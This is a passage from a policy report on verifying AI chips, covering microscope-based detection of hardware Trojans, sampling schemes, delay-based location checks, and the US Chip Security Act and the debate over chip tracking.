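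| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the densest chip. The 517 false alarms amount to about one in 6,600 cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. The software took two to five hours per chip, so imaging took most of the time.

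Puschner and colleagues expected better microscopes and software to help. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) applied an improved matching method to the same images and found every planted change, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. They also concluded that sharper images alone would not solve the problem, because some cells with different functions look almost the same in this type of image, especially in the densest generation. Designers can avoid these cells. In their 28-nanometre test design, the resulting penalty in area, speed or power was less than 0.05 per cent.

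Missing a few altered cells hardly matters when verifying a cap on computing power, since three altered cells out of 1.5 million could not add meaningful arithmetic capacity. But a change that small in the root of trust might defeat the chip's security checks. A verifier can therefore accept a less exact comparison for the arithmetic units than for the root of trust.

### Newer chips

The H100 is made with a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres, and its transistors have a different, fin-shaped structure that entered production around 2012. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips with these transistors and none on chips with the next type, which factories introduced around 2022. They conclude that outsiders cannot properly verify chips from current generations. They could also reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, which makes the published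 work hard to build on.

Government laboratories and specialist companies may well be able to do more than this literature reports. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues say that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain work.

Software for reading the pictures is improving. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) adapted an image-recognition model from Meta to trace metal wires, using pictures of 14 chips from 200 to 20 nanometres. It counted only errors that would change the circuit, such as a false break in a wire. After training on seven of the chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72 per cent on new pictures of those chips and 5.53 per cent on the other seven. The best earlier method the team could reproduce had an error rate of 22.25 per cent on the unfamiliar chips. Even the lower rates would leave many mistakes in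 a chip with billions of transistors, and Karadağ and colleagues expect people to keep correcting the results by hand. Verifiers who have the maker's layout have an easier job than those reconstructing an unknown circuit, because their software only needs to find differences from the layout.

The size of AI chips is a further obstacle. Gehrmann and colleagues estimate that preparing and imaging a chip takes weeks to months. The Bochum team needed 36 hours to image about one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip, and the H100's silicon covers 814 square millimetres. At that speed, one microscope would take about three and a half years to image a single layer of an H100, and the same rate of false alarms per square millimetre would produce about 300,000 false alarms. The H100's finer details would also need sharper pictures, which take longer. However, microscopes built for imaging chips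 exist and might be faster, and the team did not use one.

### Imaging without destroying the chip

Researchers have used X-rays to image the inside of a 7-nanometre-generation chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. But they imaged a piece less than 5 micrometres across that they had cut out of the chip, and the X-rays came from a particle accelerator the size of a building. The instrument recorded about 14,000 resolution elements per second. At that rate, imaging one square millimetre to a depth of one micrometre would take roughly 35 years. A related X-ray method does not require cutting out a piece, and it has imaged a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. For ordinary laboratories, *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that the industry has no great option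 for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres.

Infrared imaging is a cheap but coarse alternative. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, and *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) demonstrated that a slightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuits from the back while the chip is still in its product. The method resolves details of about one micrometre, which is enough to count large functional blocks and estimate the size of on-chip memories, but too coarse to show single logic gates. It works only on chips whose packaging leaves the back exposed. Huang hopes people will build databases of reference pictures, which could reveal fake chips and undisclosed revisions. Nobody appears to have published a test of the method on a data-centre AI chip.

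### Sampling and imaging under an agreement

Because the check destroys the chip, the verifier can check only a sample, which it must choose at random. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which one side presents a batch and the other picks the items to open, so the first side cannot prepare special ones for inspection. If 1 per cent of the chips do not conform, a random sample of about 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, by the same arithmetic as for the H200 tests. Destroying 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, or 0.3 per cent of the $3 billion price of 100,000 such chips. Imaging all 300 would be harder than covering that cost.

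Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to save time, all of which cost more money. Technicians could strip each copy of a chip down to a different layer, so that microscopes can photograph all the layers at once. They could process several sample chips in parallel. They could also divide each layer among many electron beams, as machines that make chip-printing masks already do with up to 260,000 beams each. Fifty microscopes as fast as the Bochum team's would cut the time to image one layer of an H100 from three and a half years to about 25 days. The verifier could also image only the parts that matter most, such as the security block.

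Imaging different layers on different copies of a chip works only if the copies are identical. It is suited to finding an extra circuit that the maker put into every chip. If only some chips contain the circuit, the verifier might image the wrong layers of those chips and miss it.

### A maker that hides something in the design

Puschner and colleagues trusted the designer, but a verifier checking a rival's chips cannot. Even if the silicon matches the disclosed design, that design may contain a backdoor, so experts would have to examine the design with the methods Baker and colleagues suggest for firmware. One of these, mathematical proof, takes a lot of labour and is difficult for complex hardware, which is another reason to concentrate on a small security block.

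Large additions are easier to find than subtle ones. An undeclared bank of arithmetic units would take up a visible area of silicon, and the verifier could ask what it was for. The chemical changes mentioned in the previous section are far subtler. Dorschel and colleagues note that specialised electron microscopy can reveal some of them, but expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. The RAND paper suggests overseeing the chips' manufacture, or using a designer and a factory that the verifier trusts, as alternatives to inspecting finished chips.

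All of these comparisons require the maker to disclose the chip's layout, which for a leading AI chip is among the maker's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure would partly compensate the maker by giving customers more confidence in its products. They add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading companies' chip designs, which may limit the harm of disclosure. That is unlikely to persuade a company whose closest rivals still lack its newest design. Disclosing the layout through hardware that protects confidential data would help only if the verifier already had reason to trust that hardware. Handing over sample chips also risks revealing the design, since the imaging used to check it can also be used to copy it. The owner would probably want the work done in a jointly guarded laboratory, with the images kept there.

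### The chips that stay in use

The chip is not running while it is under the microscope, so its owner cannot use firmware to change the images, as they might to slow the chip down during a benchmark. The images also stay valid for the life of the design.

Taking sample chips apart does not show which firmware the remaining chips run, or at what clock speed. Huang describes a gap between the time of check and the time of use, because the inspected chip only represents the one in service. Here the gap is unavoidable, since a dismantled chip can't go back into the rack. The verifier has to choose samples from the racks themselves and make sure nobody later swaps the other chips. It would need new samples only when new chips arrived, but it would have to keep checking firmware and clock speeds for as long as the agreement lasted.

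## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A verifier who takes sample chips out of a data centre also needs to know that the other chips stay there. Of the properties that could be checked remotely on deployed chips, location is the one for which a check has come closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a US bill first introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to come with a way to show that they have not been diverted to China or another forbidden destination. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

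The Chip Security Act's sponsors are responding to smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Hidden devices can follow individual suspicious deliveries, but they would be a poor way to track hundreds of thousands of chips for years.

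### Measuring distance by delay

GPS is poorly suited to checking a chip's location because satellite signals often can't get through data centre walls and are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The usual proposal instead relies on the time a message takes to travel.

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as it does for an attestation report, and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the round trip took. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

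d = c × T / 2

where T is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore, and the landmark receives the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip must be within 900 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. These figures assume that signals travel at the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of that speed, so the chip is probably well within the 900-kilometre limit.

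| Round-trip time to Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Greatest distance over fibre | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 900 km | 600 km | No |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

A slow reply does not prove smuggling, because busy networks, indirect cable routes and the chip's own processing all add delay. A chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur might sometimes take 30 milliseconds to reply. But no reply can arrive sooner than the speed of light allows, so the verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has worked on the method, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

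This gives the verifier a true upper limit on the chip's distance, which a benchmark can't provide for its speed. Unlike SAGE's deadline, the limit holds however fast the chip is, provided the verifier doesn't subtract an allowance for processing time. Subtracting one would tighten the limit, but if the chip signed faster than expected, it could be up to 150 kilometres beyond that limit for every millisecond wrongly subtracted.

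The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a Tech Times report. Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so small delays matter. An error of this size is harmless in Malaysia, which is far from China, but more of a problem near the Chinese border. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a chip's reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to show that the chip was not across the border. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), which set out the idea, judged the method much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls.

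### What the check depends on and what it misses

The formula gives a maximum distance to whatever machine holds the chip's key, which may not be the chip itself. If someone extracted the key, a computer near the landmark could answer while the chip ran in another country. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that a rival with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

Modified firmware matters less for location checks than for a speed limit, because firmware that only delays the reply makes the chip seem further away, which doesn't help the owner. It becomes dangerous if it lets others use the chip's key. Secure boot and attestation guard against this. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) also relies on remote attestation and notes that researchers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia H100s.

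The verifier also needs landmarks close to the chips and has to trust whoever runs them. One landmark places a chip within a circle on the map, and several narrow its location to the area where their circles overlap.

A correct reply doesn't reveal how fast the chip is or whether it has been in use. At the same address, an H200 running at its advertised speed, an H200 with firmware that allows higher clocks, and a chip that had sat idle for a month would all pass. The reply doesn't identify the chip's user either. A company in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, a gap that the November 2026 rule on remote access tries to close. An offline chip can't reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) adds that the method provides little information about chips in transit or in warehouses, before installation.

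### From a 180-day mandate to a list of options

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act with bipartisan support. The original Senate version would have given exporters 180 days to add location checks to their chips, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would also have required them to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or found in the wrong place. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed several ways to comply, including site audits. An August version extended the deadline to a year.

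The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the bill as an addition to the House defence bill. This version asks for "reliable verification" that nobody has diverted a chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Commerce Secretary names. It lists four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

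- "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination";
- "periodic attestations" by a US-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it has accounted for all the chips;
- "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

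An attestation here is a company's own statement, not a signed firmware report from a chip. The company has to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This would suit an American cloud company with a data centre abroad, but it would not require testing by anyone outside the company.

The Secretary could require different mechanisms for different regions and buyers, so Commerce would decide how strict the law was in practice. The mechanisms would also have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. The table assumes the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

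| Step in the June 2026 text | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the planned mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule and requirement for exported chips | One year | End of 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Two years | End of 2028 |
| Power to require mechanisms from that study | Two more years | End of 2030 |

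Commerce would repeat the study each year for three more years. Each study must estimate the cost of tampering with chips "at-scale". The mining limiter failed because a single workaround worked on every card, so the cost at scale is the right thing to estimate.

The June text is weaker on tampering than the original. Commerce's final rule "may include", but does not have to include, a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's status, after reasonable time for repairs. Reports would also cover evidence of "efforts to disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the mechanism. The duty would apply to chips that stop responding as well as chips that return suspicious results, since a smuggler would probably just keep a chip offline.

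The Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It excludes chips inside the United States and chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and other export powers had failed to deal with foreign rivals' chips, but would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

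In July 2026, Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) relayed a report that the Senate's defence bill would include the Act and two others. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's approval was the last the leaders needed.

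As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. The leaders have not yet released the final text of the defence package, and both chambers still have to pass it. The details of the June version could change.

### Announced and unannounced audits

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, criticizes the word "periodic". Rehman argues that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, as in nuclear verification, because an owner could otherwise rearrange a site before the auditors arrive. "Periodic" allows surprise visits but does not require them, so Commerce would have to add that requirement in its regulations.

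Even a visit with a few hours' notice could be an effective check on location, because bringing racks of servers back from another country takes days. Scheduling the visit weeks in advance gives the owner time to return them. The auditor should also check the chips' identity, preferably by having them sign a cryptographic challenge on the spot, because the servers in the room may not be the ones the exporter sold.

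The larger problem is that BIS may not be able to afford enough visits. If it chose one site in ten at random each year, a site that had passed its chips on would have only a 27 per cent chance of a visit within three years (1 − 0.9³). Avellar expects BIS to remain short of resources even if Congress grants the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027. Video inspections would be cheaper, but an owner could stage them or generate the footage with AI. Avellar would therefore use delay checks first and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

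### Cost and viability

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most detailed recent assessment and comes to a similar conclusion. It compared the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favours a central system of signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Delay checks cost less than inspections and scale better.

CSET expects location checks to come at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The servers may well be cheap, but keeping accurate records of who has which chip and investigating chips that stop responding would take staff. If 1 per cent of 500,000 chips were offline on a given day for ordinary reasons, staff would have 5,000 cases to sort through.

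CSET also thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate. It expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but not to stop smuggling. It recommends a trial period in which companies can choose their own methods, which is close to the bill's approach. After that, BIS could choose a single method or keep letting companies choose.

Responsibility for the records is a less obvious problem. Chips change hands, and a reseller that doesn't know where a chip should be can't report it missing. CSET would make one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, whether BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The June text would let Commerce keep a register of the location and current user of every exported chip. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks, because a chip maker would have a conflict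 of interest in checking its own customers.

### The dispute over tracking and backdoors

Supporters argue that the government cannot enforce a ban without knowing where the chips are. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group affiliated with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three bills, told the December hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

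The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so Foster's recollection is the only evidence for the remark, though Nvidia's own software makes it plausible.

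The two statements are also less contradictory than they look. A company might be able to time a signed reply from its newest chips and still doubt that anyone can run a reliable system for every exported chip, through several resales and in countries with strict data laws. The evidence suggests that the timing is feasible, but there is little evidence that such a system would be. In March 2026 it was fair to call a compulsory worldwide system "untested", and it still is.

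Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location is meaningful only in context. The second objection holds even if tracking works, since a chip whose location is known can still serve a forbidden user. Supporters can reply that location checks were never meant to replace checks on customers.

Security is the more contentious issue. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location features could give attackers a new way into systems that use the chips. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids such things,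 that delay checks use security features the chips already have, and that site audits are available for offline data centres.

Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, nothing in the bill may be construed to "direct" the Secretary to require a kill switch, and the Secretary's other enforcement powers remain intact. The bill would therefore not create a kill switch, but it would not stop a later administration from seeking one under another law. A chip can answer a timed challenge without accepting commands, so the risk of new weaknesses depends on the software that connects the chip to the landmark and on how well its makers test it. The text explicitly requires Commerce to study new vulnerabilities only for the stronger mechanisms that might follow later.

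China has treated the idea as a threat. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. A year later, when the Senate moved to add the three bills to the defence package, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but a Chinese buyer who reads that US authorities hide trackers in shipments has some reason to doubt official assurances.

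### Nvidia's own tracking tool

Nvidia already offers software close to what the bill describes. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, is free and open source. It monitors a customer's GPUs, verifies their integrity cryptographically and shows where they are. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates location from server data and communication delays.

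The software was optional until 30 November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. Customers can use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is a substantial trial but equal to only 5 to 7 per cent of the H100s that NVIDIA shipped in 2024 alone, by the estimate cited earlier.

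The announcement gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing. Voltgrid News also reports that the attestation behind the tool works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. The H100 can sign reports too, so the limit seems to come from the tool's support for older chips rather than the hardware. Customers may accept the requirement with little protest if it helps them buy chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia said the company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new rules could slow honest business.

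### An export condition and an agreement between states

This kind of check is enforceable because buyers want the chips. A neocloud that refuses it can lose its supply from Nvidia, and the United States does not need the consent of the neocloud's government. The same condition would apply to H200s licensed for sale to China, so Chinese buyers would have to let an American system query their chips. Beijing could respond by telling its companies not to buy them.

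An export controller wants to know that a chip is not in China. If the United States and China agreed to limit each other's computing power, the United States would want to know that a chip in China was still at its declared site, and China would want the same assurance about chips in the United States. A delay check has an error of at least 32 kilometres, so it could not distinguish between two data centres in the same industrial district. It could still show that a chip had not moved to another province, which would be useful between inspections.

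The equipment would also need new owners. An American landmark near a Chinese data centre would have to be on Chinese soil, where China could interfere with it, and a Chinese landmark near a data centre in Virginia would face the same risk from the United States. The BIS-certified operator that CSET proposes would be no more acceptable to Beijing than the laboratories BIS approves for the H200 tests. Each side might run its own landmarks under the other's supervision, or both might agree on an operator from a third country.

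The keys are a harder problem because, as with attestation, each government would have to trust that the other's chip maker had not kept copies. An owner who smuggles Nvidia chips does not control how the keys are made, but a government that works with its own chip maker might. The Chip Security Act would not give either side practice with this problem, because it does not cover Huawei's chips or chips in American data centres.

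Avellar expects export controls to be a testing ground for methods that a later agreement might use. This seems right for routine questions such as how often compliant chips stop responding, how long repairs take and how many leads turn out to be real. Both governments could use those figures to negotiate how long a chip may go without responding before the other side has the right to send an inspector.
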